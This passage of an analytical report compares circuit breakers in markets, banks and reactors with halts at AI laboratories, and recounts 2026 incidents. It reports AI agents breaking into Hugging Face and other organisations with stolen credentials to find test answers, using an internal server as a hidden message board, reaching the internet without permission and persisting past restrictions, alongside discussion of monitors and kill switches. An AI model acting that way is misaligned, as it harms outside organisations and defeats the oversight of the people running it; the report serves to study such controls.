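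Other features of the market halt have no counterpart in AI development. An index company that doesn't trade the shares publishes the S&P 500 every second, whereas METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to roughly estimate the company's pace. All the exchanges stop together, so no trader gains by carrying on, but a laboratory that stops alone loses ground to its rivals. A 15-minute halt gives traders time to read the news and look for buyers, while nobody could check a new model for hidden flaws in that time.

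### The magnet effect

China's securities regulator introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016, after a sharp fall in share prices the year before. A 5% drop in the main share index would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% drop would close the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the market fell 5% and halted. Seven minutes after it reopened, the drop reached 7%. Three days later the market hit both thresholds again, and the whole session lasted half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that same day.

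Many traders blamed a magnet effect, in which people rush to sell before a halt and so trigger it. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, show how this could happen even if nobody panics. Their model has two groups of investors who disagree about how fast company earnings will grow. The optimists borrow money to buy extra shares, which is normally a tolerable risk because they can sell as soon as bad news arrives. If the market closes, they can't sell and might be unable to repay their debts. So when it closes, no optimist is willing to hold shares with borrowed money, and the price has to fall to what the pessimists will pay. Because the optimists know this in advance, they start selling while the market is still some way above the threshold, which pushes the price towards it.

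The model implies that a regulator who relies on price records from before a breaker existed will underestimate how often it will trip. If the market fell 5% only once every few years without a breaker, one set at 5% will trip more often than that, because it will cause early selling that the old records don't include.

The published version of the paper, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), also includes evidence from real trading. According to Vereckey, they used futures prices from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. As the market neared a threshold, prices swung more, and the swings grew faster the closer it got. Large falls also became more likely and trading increased. This fits the model, though a market that has just lost 5% would probably be volatile even without a circuit breaker.

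The MWCB Working Group disagrees, at least about the 7% and 13% thresholds. It argues that if the thresholds attracted prices, the index should have reached 7% on 11 March 2020, when it fell 6.07% and then turned around, and should have reached 13% after each of the four halts, when it kept falling but stopped short. But the index fell as far as 6% on only five days under the current rule, and on four of them it went on to 7%. On 16 March it came within a percentage point of 13%. Five days from a single crisis are too few to show whether the thresholds attract prices.

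A circuit breaker may be worth having even if the magnet effect is real. An earlier abstract of the same paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), says the overall effect on investors can be good or bad, depending on whether they trade mainly to share risks or out of irrational speculation. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds, again in a model, that the side effects are milder if the trigger is the size of the price swings instead of the price itself. Chen similarly wants regulators to look for direct signs that trading has become disorderly. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, call circuit breakers "ill-understood and understudied".

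### Whether a laboratory would rush

No study has looked at whether an AI laboratory would rush its work before an expected halt, so what follows is conjecture. A halt leaves expensive chips idle, which makes a training run finished just before it more valuable than the same run finished afterwards. Researchers could start their largest experiments early, skip some checks, or generate as much training data as they can beforehand.

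Whether rushing would bring the halt forward depends on the trigger. If the trigger is the amount of compute in use or the pace of progress, rushing moves the laboratory towards it, just as selling moves a market towards its own halt. A laboratory can't bring the halt on by rushing if the trigger is the end of a training run, as under a rule like Anthropic's 14-day wait, but it could delay declaring the run finished or use the unfinished model for research in the meantime.

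Laboratories may also have less reason than traders to rush before a halt. A single trader is too small to keep the index above its threshold, so the only protection is to sell early. A laboratory controls its own pace and can stay just below its threshold for as long as it likes. It may also control the measurement that triggers the halt, which is a worse problem than rushing.

A threshold shared between laboratories would put each of them in the position of a trader who expects a market halt. If one company's crossing halted all of them, no laboratory could prevent the halt alone, and each would want to finish its own run first. A shared halt is otherwise the best answer to laboratories that learn from each other. One remedy would be to count the work a laboratory does in the weeks before a halt against what it may do afterward, so that rushing gains nothing.

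### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Market-wide halts respond to the behaviour of all traders at once. An agent that escapes from a test is more like one firm's software running out of control. Finance's best-documented case is Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) puts the firm's loss at over $460 million, up from $440 million in early reports.

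The trouble began in Knight's order router, which divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained Power Peg, code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had stopped Power Peg once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again. In late July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked. The new software used a switch that had once turned on Power Peg, and on the eighth server it still did.

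| 1 August 2012 | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 8:01 | An internal system emails staff 97 times before the market opens, naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight didn't design these emails as alerts, and staff generally don't read them. |
| 9:30 | The market opens. The eighth server sends order after order for customers whose orders are already complete. |
| Around the open | Senior staff see a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Nothing connects that limit to the router. |
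| Over the next 45 minutes | Staff search for the fault while the router keeps trading. In one attempted fix they remove the new software from the seven servers that work, and the old code starts up there too. |
| About 10:15 | The orders stop. |

By then 212 customer orders had turned into 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight had bought roughly $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short another $3.15 billion.

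The order-size filter praised in the 2016 discussion would have done little here, because the router had split the orders into small pieces. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so the account's $2 million limit on the running total would have stopped the router almost immediately if Knight had connected the two. Knight knew how to build such a control, since one of its trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies.

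Knight also had a compliance department, which had reviewed and approved the firm's controls. But the department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, and never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In later reviews, a senior member of the business unit under review had to approve the work, so the reviews were far from independent. Knight had also had a warning the previous October, when leftover test data cost it almost $7.5 million, but it fixed only that fault.

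The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, was already in force and was meant to prevent this. It requires brokers to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look mistaken or duplicated. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year. The broker must also have direct and exclusive control of the limits, so that customers who trade through its connection can't loosen or avoid them. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

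The placement of limits carries over well to an AI laboratory, where the people who run the computing cluster would set the caps and the research teams whose jobs run on it couldn't change them. Running totals also carry over, for chips in use or outside connections opened. Deciding what else to count is harder. meelod notes in *Useful Is Not Governable* that a position limit has a clear meaning in trading, while the equivalent for an AI agent might be messages sent, money spent, data read or actions that nobody can undo.

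The National Law Review suggests borrowing a different part of financial regulation. Brokers must name the people who supervise their automated systems, and an AI company could likewise name a senior person who answers for an autonomous system and has the authority to pause it. That would settle who makes the decision, even outside working hours. Naming someone does little by itself, though. Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate in March 2012 without noticing that its wording failed to certify what the rule required.

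After Knight's loss, the SEC pressed trading platforms to install kill switches that could cut a firm off from the market. *Kill switches may lead to systemic risk, expert warns*, on the trade site Risk.net, reports fears that these could backfire. That seems plausible because a firm that is cut off can't sell what it holds or complete the second half of a hedged trade, and others who depended on it may have to trade in a hurry. Still, an early cut-off would clearly have been better for Knight than 45 minutes of uncontrolled trading.

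The worry applies more strongly to AI if the same models attack and defend. A switch that stops every copy of a model would also stop the copies that monitor other agents or repair security holes. An agent halted halfway through changing software may leave it worse than before. As meelod points out, stopping a model also doesn't reverse the effects of what it has done. A laboratory would therefore need to know in advance which jobs it can safely stop and which need a person or a simpler program to take over.

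### Risk departments at banks

The people who reviewed Knight's controls had little power over its traders. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, asked whether more powerful risk staff make a difference. They studied 72 listed bank holding companies, which owned 78% of US banking assets at the end of 2007, and gave each a yearly score based on six facts:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
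- whether that officer was a senior executive
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

Ellul and Yerramilli set the weights with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, so they didn't have to decide which facts matter most. They measured a bank's risk by its average share-price loss on the worst 5% of trading days each year, which was 4.7% for the average bank.

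During the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, banks that had scored higher in 2005 and 2006 had smaller losses on their worst days, fewer bad loans and higher profits relative to their assets. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower risk in the next, even when comparing different years at the same bank. However, the simple correlation between score and risk is not statistically significant. The link appears only after adjusting for factors such as size, because large banks with riskier businesses tend to have stronger risk departments.

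The result may reflect a bank's caution rather than the effect of its risk department, since a cautious bank may both take fewer risks and pay its risk officer well. Banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 didn't strengthen their risk departments more than other banks did, and had weaker ones over the following decade, which suggests that each bank had a fixed attitude to risk. Further tests suggest that changes in attitude can't explain the whole result, but Ellul and Yerramilli admit that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

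A later law, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, made a better test possible. It required listed US banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that the law forced to make these changes with banks that had already made them, and with banks just below the size thresholds. Neither the committee nor the officer had a clear effect on risk, though there was weak evidence that the officer increased it. Risk fell after the law passed, but not because of these changes. The journal version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and Haubrich), also finds no causal effect.

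The two studies are compatible because the first study's score largely measured the chief risk officer's standing, while the law mostly required a committee and a job title. About 80% of the yearly records in that study showed a chief risk officer, but only about 20% showed one among the five best-paid executives. Drexel LeBow's *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* adds that banks nearly doubled their use of the word "risk" between 2005 and 2015, and that this increase was also unrelated to the required appointments.

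The bank studies are the most relevant evidence on risk-control units, and they're discouraging for anyone who hopes to create one by decree. The White House accord of September 2026 calls for a board committee at AI companies, much as Dodd-Frank called for one at banks. The bank studies suggest that a better test is whether the head of the unit has about the same rank and pay as the head of research. Nobody could repeat the studies on AI laboratories, because there are only a handful. Share prices would also be a poor measure of the dangers, most of which would fall on people other than the shareholders.

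### Reactor trips

A nuclear reactor has a control system and a protection system. The control system makes small adjustments all day to keep power and temperature steady. The protection system shuts the reactor down, but only if a measurement leaves its permitted range. US regulations require enough separation between the two that the protection system still works if the control system fails.

Suppose, for example, that a reactor's control and protection systems relied on one power sensor, and that it stuck at a reading that was too low. The control system would raise the power to correct the apparent shortfall. The protection system would receive the same low reading and would not shut the reactor down, so a single fault would both cause the danger and hide it. With separate sensors, the power would rise until the protection system detected the increase and shut the reactor down.

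In pressurised-water reactors, a common design, electromagnets hold the control rods, which absorb neutrons, above the core. A trip (emergency shutdown) cuts power to the magnets, and the rods fall under their own weight and stop the chain reaction within a few seconds. Because the rods need power to stay up, a power failure or a cut cable also shuts the reactor down. OpenAI's alarm rule does not default to a halt in this way.

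Many reactors have four separate sets of sensors and trip only if at least two of them agree. Suppose each set has a 1 in 100 chance of giving a false alarm and the same chance of missing a real danger, and that the failures are unrelated (invented figures). Requiring two of the four to agree lowers the chance of a false trip to about 1 in 1,700 and of a missed trip to about 1 in 250,000. Voting reduces both kinds of error at once, which adjusting a single monitor's sensitivity can't do. For this to work, the failures have to be unrelated, as they do for OpenAI's two levels of blocking controls.

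False trips are expensive. A large reactor produces about 1,000 megawatts, so at an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour, each lost day costs almost $1 million in electricity. Trips also carry a safety risk, because each one strains the equipment and relies on backup systems to work. For this reason the US regulator counts unplanned trips and gives a plant extra attention if it has more than about three a year. American reactors typically tripped several times a year in the early 1980s and now average less than one. Operators achieved this largely by fixing the causes of the trips while keeping the protection in place.

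The trip itself can fail. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, the protection system correctly signalled a trip, but the two switches that should have cut the power stuck. Operators shut the reactor down by hand within about half a minute. Investigators found that the same failure had gone unnoticed three days earlier because an operator had tripped the reactor by hand at almost the same moment. The regulator then asked plants to review the cause of every unplanned trip before restarting. That is a much firmer condition for restarting than OpenAI's confidence in its safeguards. OpenAI's September escape involved a similar failure of the final step.

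A protection system can also fail because people override it or because it is badly designed. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators had blocked several automatic shutdown signals so that a test could continue. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, a design flaw in the control rods briefly increased the reactor's power.

Stopping the chain reaction doesn't make a reactor safe immediately. Just after shutdown, the fuel still gives off about 6% of the heat it produces at full power, and it needs cooling for a long time. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the reactor shut down automatically within seconds, as designed, but about half the core later melted because operators had cut back the emergency cooling. The three reactors running at Fukushima in 2011 also shut down automatically, as designed, but melted after the tsunami disabled their cooling.

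A halted training run is easier to keep safe than a shut-down reactor, which still needs cooling. The unfinished model is a set of files on a disk, and it does nothing unless somebody steals it or starts it again. The development loop has no equally clear safe state, because older models continue to do research and code that a flawed model wrote last month remains in use. A laboratory would have to decide beforehand what else to stop or check after a halt, much as a reactor operator plans for cooling.

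Separation, safe defaults, voting and regular tests could all be used in AI development, and none of them requires anyone to understand how an AI model works internally. The limits are harder to copy. Engineers set a reactor to shut down well below the calculated temperature at which its fuel fails, but nobody can calculate the level of capability, or the pace of progress, at which an AI model becomes uncontrollable.

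Halting also carries different commercial risks for a reactor's owner and an AI laboratory. When a reactor trips, other power stations supply the electricity and the owner loses some money. The regulator can impose the same limits on the owner's competitors, and they gain no lasting lead from a few days of the owner's lost output anyway. A laboratory that halts for a few weeks has no assurance that its competitors will face the same limits or that they won't gain a lasting lead.

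## What happened when AI laboratories halted work in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted parts of their work in 2026 without knowing whether their competitors would do the same, and Meta held back a model. These halts are more direct evidence than anything from stock exchanges or reactors because they happened inside the laboratories where the development loop runs. But nearly every fact about them comes from the company that halted, often weeks afterwards.

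### A restart that came too soon

OpenAI's four best-documented halts differ a lot in what they stopped.

| | Early July | July and August | September | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | agents overloaded a shared internal server | agents broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research systems | a research model reached the internet | worries about unauthorised behaviour |
| First to notice | OpenAI, through the outage | Hugging Face | OpenAI's monitoring | OpenAI's researchers |
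| Who decided | OpenAI staff | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| What stopped | cybersecurity tests | many research jobs that used tools, some reinforcement learning, the largest planned run | reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | the public release |
| What continued | other research | smaller training runs and tests | presumably work with weaker models | work inside the company, subject to the September pause |
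| Length | at most 4 days | 2 weeks for the reinforcement learning, perhaps 39 days for the largest run | 11 days | open-ended |
| Before restart | repairs to the server | new safeguards, job by job | simulated attacks, then repairs | no condition reported |
| Known cost | no figure | "great cost and delays", no figure | no figure | no figure |

In its August posts, OpenAI says only that "we" paused the work, so it is unclear who gave the orders or whether anyone inside the company objected.

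The early-July halt was largely unplanned. It began when the internal server that agents had been using to message each other broke down. An internal team had noticed an agent using the server this way in late May, and had also seen agents use the internet without permission. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with the breakdown in July did not know that agents were using the server as a message board or understand how much they were communicating. Security staff blocked a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server. The cybersecurity tests were running again by 8 July.

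That same day, agents regained their message board and internet access. From 10 July they used stolen credentials and unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face. They were looking for the answers to a test, although most of them already had those answers. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring to check how they had found the answers, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

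This sequence is the best evidence from 2026 on restart conditions. OpenAI had made sure the server worked again but hadn't established why the agents had overloaded it. Since Salem, American nuclear plants have had to review the cause of a shutdown before restarting. A similar review at OpenAI might well have found what the internal team saw in May.

### Who noticed the intrusion

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came three days later and was about the agents' attack on OpenAI's research systems. Staff began stopping the tests that day and connected the two attacks on 20 July. When OpenAI first told the public on 21 July, it credited its security team with discovering the unusual activity. That was true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in to its systems.

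By OpenAI's timeline, 54 days passed between the first unauthorised internet access, on 26 May, and the start of the wider response. The tests were measuring how well OpenAI's models could attack computers. They were not covered by the AI monitors that read agents' reasoning, and they lacked many of the protections that OpenAI gives its customers. When the company later ran the same kind of test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software around the model, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some comparisons.

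Outsiders also noticed other incidents first. On 29 July Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, told OpenAI that models had reached the real internet during one of its exercises, as OpenAI later disclosed. The UK's AI Security Institute helped identify further activity. Google disclosed only in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had hacked into three companies during a test in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

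A circuit breaker that relies only on a laboratory's internal alarms would have missed some of these cases or tripped late. A laboratory could let a credible report from a victim or an evaluator trip the breaker on its own, and give outsiders a phone number that reaches somebody with the power to stop a run. This would lead to some false reports, but stopping one group of tests for a few hours causes little disruption.

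### What OpenAI stopped in July and August

After tracing the attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited form of code execution fairly quickly, while other jobs had to wait. It also blocked access to the model mainly responsible for the attack.

The agents had got into four services besides Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of that activity was less serious than the break-in, but the company clearly did not know the full extent of the problem when it chose what to halt.

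The best-known part of the response is the two-week pause in reinforcement learning that OpenAI announced on 18 August. The pause applied to the latest models "intended for deployment", so as worded it would not have covered the model behind the intrusion, which was never intended for deployment. OpenAI dealt with that model separately, but the wording matters for the development loop because the loop can run on any model researchers have, including those they never plan to deploy.

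OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. It wanted to observe smaller runs first, check its safeguards and collect more evidence that the models behaved as intended, but it did not say how much evidence would be enough. The run was still on hold on 26 August, and OpenAI later said it began on 28 August. If the hold started when OpenAI traced the attack on 20 July, it lasted 39 days. OpenAI may have had good evidence by then, but outsiders had no standard to judge it against.

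The treatment of Astra came closest to a real circuit breaker, because a condition fixed in advance stopped at least some of the work. OpenAI had set a threshold for critical cyber capability long before, and on 7 August it decided that Astra might have reached it. It then required its strictest security for work on the model, and on 18 August many Astra jobs were still waiting to move to environments that met the new requirements. However, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework that contained the threshold at the same time. OpenAI described the rewrite as broadening its safeguards, which may be fair, but a company is not bound very tightly by a rule it can revise while applying it.

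OpenAI describes the cost only as substantial engineering work and "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also moved staff to security, safety and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended). A figure for the delay would be much more useful to other laboratories than this general description, and probably wouldn't reveal many secrets.

### Eleven days in September

Press reports differ on the date of the escape that led to OpenAI's next pause. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September. But OpenAI's own post, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced Model Training After Security Overhaul*, puts the restart on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began. That points to 20 September, which also matches the detailed accounts of the alarm and the failed shutdown. NDTV's date may be a typo for 20 September.

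The September pause was the closest any laboratory came to cutting the loop, because it covered the internal use of OpenAI's frontier models as well as their reinforcement learning. For 11 days, the newest models presumably contributed very little to building their successors. OpenAI has not published how much its research slowed, though the pause was an unusually good opportunity to measure it.

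OpenAI used the halt to test its own defences. Teams of AI agents escaped from restricted environments in several ways. They also found a flaw in a data compression tool that much ordinary web software relies on, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before it resumed training, OpenAI repaired the weaknesses the agents had found, barred frontier training from the internet, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

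This restart had a much better basis than the one on 8 July, because OpenAI had looked for weaknesses beyond the configuration error that caused the escape and had found some. But the standard it reports is modest. The testers found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors, which doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

OpenAI published this account on 23 October, 22 days after training resumed, so anyone who disagreed with the restart could only have objected afterwards.

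### Halts that began with a worry

OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU reported that OpenAI made the decision on 28 September because of concerns among its researchers. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's greater capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Internal warnings seem to have worked in this case, since no outside company had to report a break-in first. However, they came during the September pause, when management was probably more willing than usual to listen.

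Withholding a release does little to slow the development loop. Researchers inside the company may still be able to use the model, and chips that would have served customers become free for other work, so withholding it could even speed up research slightly. Protecting the public from direct misuse of the model is still a good reason to withhold it.

OpenAI had stopped the internal use of a model once before. That model could work on a task for a very long time, and it often kept trying when it ran into a restriction, whereas earlier models usually gave up and returned to the user. In July, OpenAI described how this persistence led the model to look for ways to act outside its closed environment, including during an exercise in speeding up the training of a small language model. That exercise was small-scale AI research, so this case is closer to the development loop than the cybersecurity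 tests were.

Meta's delay is the least documented. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that its Muse AI had hacked another company during cybersecurity testing by Irregular, and blamed a misconfiguration that gave the model internet access. In September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said Meta had delayed releasing a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry didn't need to slow down. Meta has not publicly linked the delay to the August incident, and it's unclear how long the delay lasted or what ended it.

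The evaluator Irregular ran the exercises in which both OpenAI's and Meta's models reached the real internet by mistake. Two laboratories that use the same evaluator can therefore suffer the same kind of error, even if they are otherwise independent. AI companies would benefit from checking whether their other supposedly separate safeguards depend on one supplier.

### Anthropic in the summer and in November

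Anthropic halted work after an incident in the summer and without one in November.

| | July and August | November |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | tests in which Claude might have reached, and in three cases had hacked, real organisations | no incident, but a stricter standard for safety |
| First to notice | Anthropic, in a review of past tests | nobody, since there was no incident |
| Who decided | Anthropic | Anthropic |
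| What stopped | external cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training environments | pretraining of the next model, general release of new frontier models, full internal deployment of one |
| What continued | other training and research | research with existing models |
| Length | several weeks for the training environments | at least six weeks for pretraining |
| Before restart | no condition reported | Anthropic has to be satisfied with its progress |
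| Known cost | about 150 engineers moved | over 100 more staff moved, "costly delays" |

Anthropic says it halted external cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July. That was two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, so the admission probably prompted the halt. A week later Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. It also moved about 150 engineers to security and related work and, for several weeks, paused the training environments it considered riskier.

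If OpenAI's disclosure was the cause, one company's accident prompted another to search, and the search found real break-ins that nobody had connected with Claude. Airlines learn from each other's accidents similarly. This learning depends on companies publishing accidents quickly, which a company is less likely to do if it expects to suffer for it alone.

The November delay is more interesting for the development loop because no incident preceded it, a point Amodei stressed in his essay. In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) contrasts the delay with OpenAI's September pause, which followed an escape. Two months before the delay, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had argued that safety work needs time to keep up and that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. So Amodei, who announced the delay, was at least partly worried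 about speed.

Anthropic is using the time mainly for security and alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to this work, chiefly from the teams that train and run its models, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It isn't clear how many of these people are among the 150 engineers from the summer. Taking senior people off model development may slow progress more than postponing the training run, because the research they would have done is lost.

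Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, some of unknown severity. Amodei considers that scale typical of what AI tools now find across the industry. The company is setting up heavily restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and replacing other companies' software with its own, partly written by Claude. Replacing the software removes the kind of third-party flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited, but it makes Anthropic's security depend more on code from the model it is trying to contain.

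Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, although it had kept updating its existing model lines in the months before. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) also reports that Anthropic delayed the internal deployment of one frontier model. Anthropic has published fewer details about this delay than about the postponed training.

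Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its own progress, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Some of the listed work would be easy to turn into a real restart condition. For example, Anthropic could specify which clusters must be ready and which attacks they must withstand before the run begins.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company had been on the stock market for only 11 days, and the price had fallen below its initial level the week before, so the rise is very little evidence of what the delay cost. It is some evidence that a listed company can announce a halt without an immediate fall in its share price.

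### An outside look at OpenAI's monitoring

From 21 July to 11 August, while OpenAI was still dealing with the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to the company to examine its safeguards in a trial of embedded evaluation. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

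The reviewers found several new weaknesses, including some in agent monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched all those that affected its production safeguards. The reviewers had not verified this when they published their summary on 22 October.

Two researchers found these problems in three weeks, which suggests that even a small outside team can add to a company's own checks. But the review covered the monitoring in place on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding the system during the visit. The review therefore can't confirm that the new safeguards justified either the 28 August or the 1 October restart.

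OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. Unlike METR in its later work at Anthropic, the reviewers could not independently disclose any removals. They expect more openness next time. AI companies understandably worry that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals, and there are good reasons not to publish a guide to unpatched weaknesses. Neither concern seems to require secrecy about whether the company removed anything.

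Like other embedded evaluators, the reviewers could not stop anything themselves. No outside body ordered any of the 2026 halts, and the laboratories did not need outside approval to restart.

### Whether the halts helped

The laboratories have shown that they can halt substantial work for days or weeks and then resume it. OpenAI stopped the internal use of its best models for 11 days, and Anthropic could postpone its next big training run by at least six weeks just after going public. This weakens the claim that a halt is technically or commercially impossible. But the companies chose the timing and scope themselves, and presumably avoided the most damaging halts. Their experience doesn't show how they would cope with a halt of six months, or one at the worst moment for their business.

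The halts' effect on safety is much harder to judge. OpenAI restarted its tests on 8 July, and agents were back on the internet the same day. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, and the next escape came 23 days later. KTVU's end-of-November list of incidents includes no new escape at OpenAI after the restart on 1 October. That suggests improvement, but an incident can take four months to become public, as Google's case shows, so escapes since October may still come to light.

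The response also became faster. In the summer OpenAI took 54 days to get from the first unauthorised internet access to a general response. In September the run ended within three hours, even though the automatic shutdown failed. The expanded monitoring probably explains much of the improvement, but the September escape involved a different model and may have been easier to spot. A proper comparison would have required running similar agents at the same time without the new safeguards, which nobody did and which would have been reckless.

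The repairs may also have mattered more than the pause. OpenAI could have fixed many of the same weaknesses while training continued, and Anthropic can move staff to security without postponing a training run. A halt helps if it stops dangerous work during the repairs or frees people to make them. The companies' accounts combine these effects, so the 2026 record can't show how much each contributed.

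Almost none of the halts responded to the speed of the development loop, which is their biggest limitation as a way to slow it. Most followed an agent's escape or a worry about what a model might do. These are sensible reasons to stop, but a laboratory whose agents stayed inside their environments could accelerate just as much without triggering such a halt. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic covers the summer when the company paused its riskier training environments, so that pause did not stop the acceleration.

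Anthropic's November delay might be an exception. Amodei announced it 20 days after the company said it had met its own acceleration threshold, the order one would expect if the speed of development had tripped a circuit breaker. But the threshold did not require a halt, and Amodei presented the delay as a choice to meet a higher safety standard. In the same essay, he called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The measurement may well have influenced him, but another chief executive could have seen the same figures and started the run in November.

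Mathur reports that Anthropic now assesses significant algorithmic advances before using them in training, checking whether they are safe and whether people can still monitor the resulting models. This measure has attracted little attention, but it might affect the loop more than any of these halts. If Anthropic rejects a large share of the advances, the assessment lowers the loop's operational closure, which a temporary halt does not. If Anthropic approves nearly all of them after a short wait, the assessment only adds to the feedback delay.

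## How much time the controls cost, and who bears it

A short wait can take up most of the schedule once AI makes the rest of the work fast. Suppose a laboratory needs 90 days of work to produce a better model and then spends 10 days on a safety review. The review takes 10% of the 100-day cycle. If AI makes the work ten times faster and the review still takes 10 days, the cycle shrinks to 19 days and the review takes 53% of it. To the researchers, the review now looks like the main obstacle, even though it is no slower than before.

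| Invented example | Days of work | Days of review | Review's share of the cycle | Cycles a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 90 | 10 | 10% | 3.7 |
| Work ten times faster | 9 | 10 | 53% | 19 |
| Work and review ten times faster | 9 | 1 | 10% | 36.5 |
| Work takes no time, review unchanged | 0 | 10 | 100% | 36.5 |

The speed penalty, which is the time review adds relative to the same work without it, rises from 11% to 111%. The laboratory still completes cycles about five times as fast as before, so review cancels only part of the speedup from AI. But review also limits the laboratory to 36.5 cycles a year, even if the research itself took no time.

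These figures assume that research stops during the review. If researchers start on the next model while reviewers check the last one, the laboratory can finish a cycle roughly every 10 days instead of every 19. As under Anthropic's 14-day rule, the researchers then have to wait to use the newest model, so the review adds to the feedback delay but takes up hardly any working time.

### Automating the review or accepting the limit

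A laboratory in this position has a strong incentive to let AI do the review. If that cuts the review from ten days to one, the cycle falls from 19 days to 10 and the laboratory develops models almost twice as fast. But the review would be less independent, especially if the same model wrote and reviewed the work.

The alternative is to keep the 10-day review and accept that it limits the speed of development as well as providing a check. That may be an advantage if speed is part of the danger. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would also limit speed, and he wants a government agency to be able to lengthen it substantially.

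Hiring more reviewers shortens a review only if they can divide the work. Ten people can read ten reports at once, but adding people can't shorten a test that requires observing a model for a week. A laboratory could also let AI handle routine checks and keep people for the few most important decisions, such as whether to start a training run. If that took one day of automated checks and two days of human judgement, the review would take up 25% of a 12-day cycle. Deciding which checks are routine is difficult, and the laboratory should preferably do it before it is under time pressure.

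### What software companies did

The best evidence on this choice comes from ordinary software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year. The goal measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes accepted into the shared code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

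By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only part of that increase was due to AI. Developers had started using AI at different times, so He and colleagues could compare the change in each developer's output with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their preferred estimate from this comparison is a 46% increase. Two other methods put the average effect of adoption at only about 14% and 18%, and neither result is clearly distinguishable from zero, though these methods probably understate an effect that grows with practice.

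The company's pull requests increased 3.1-fold but its reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before the target | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| With at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
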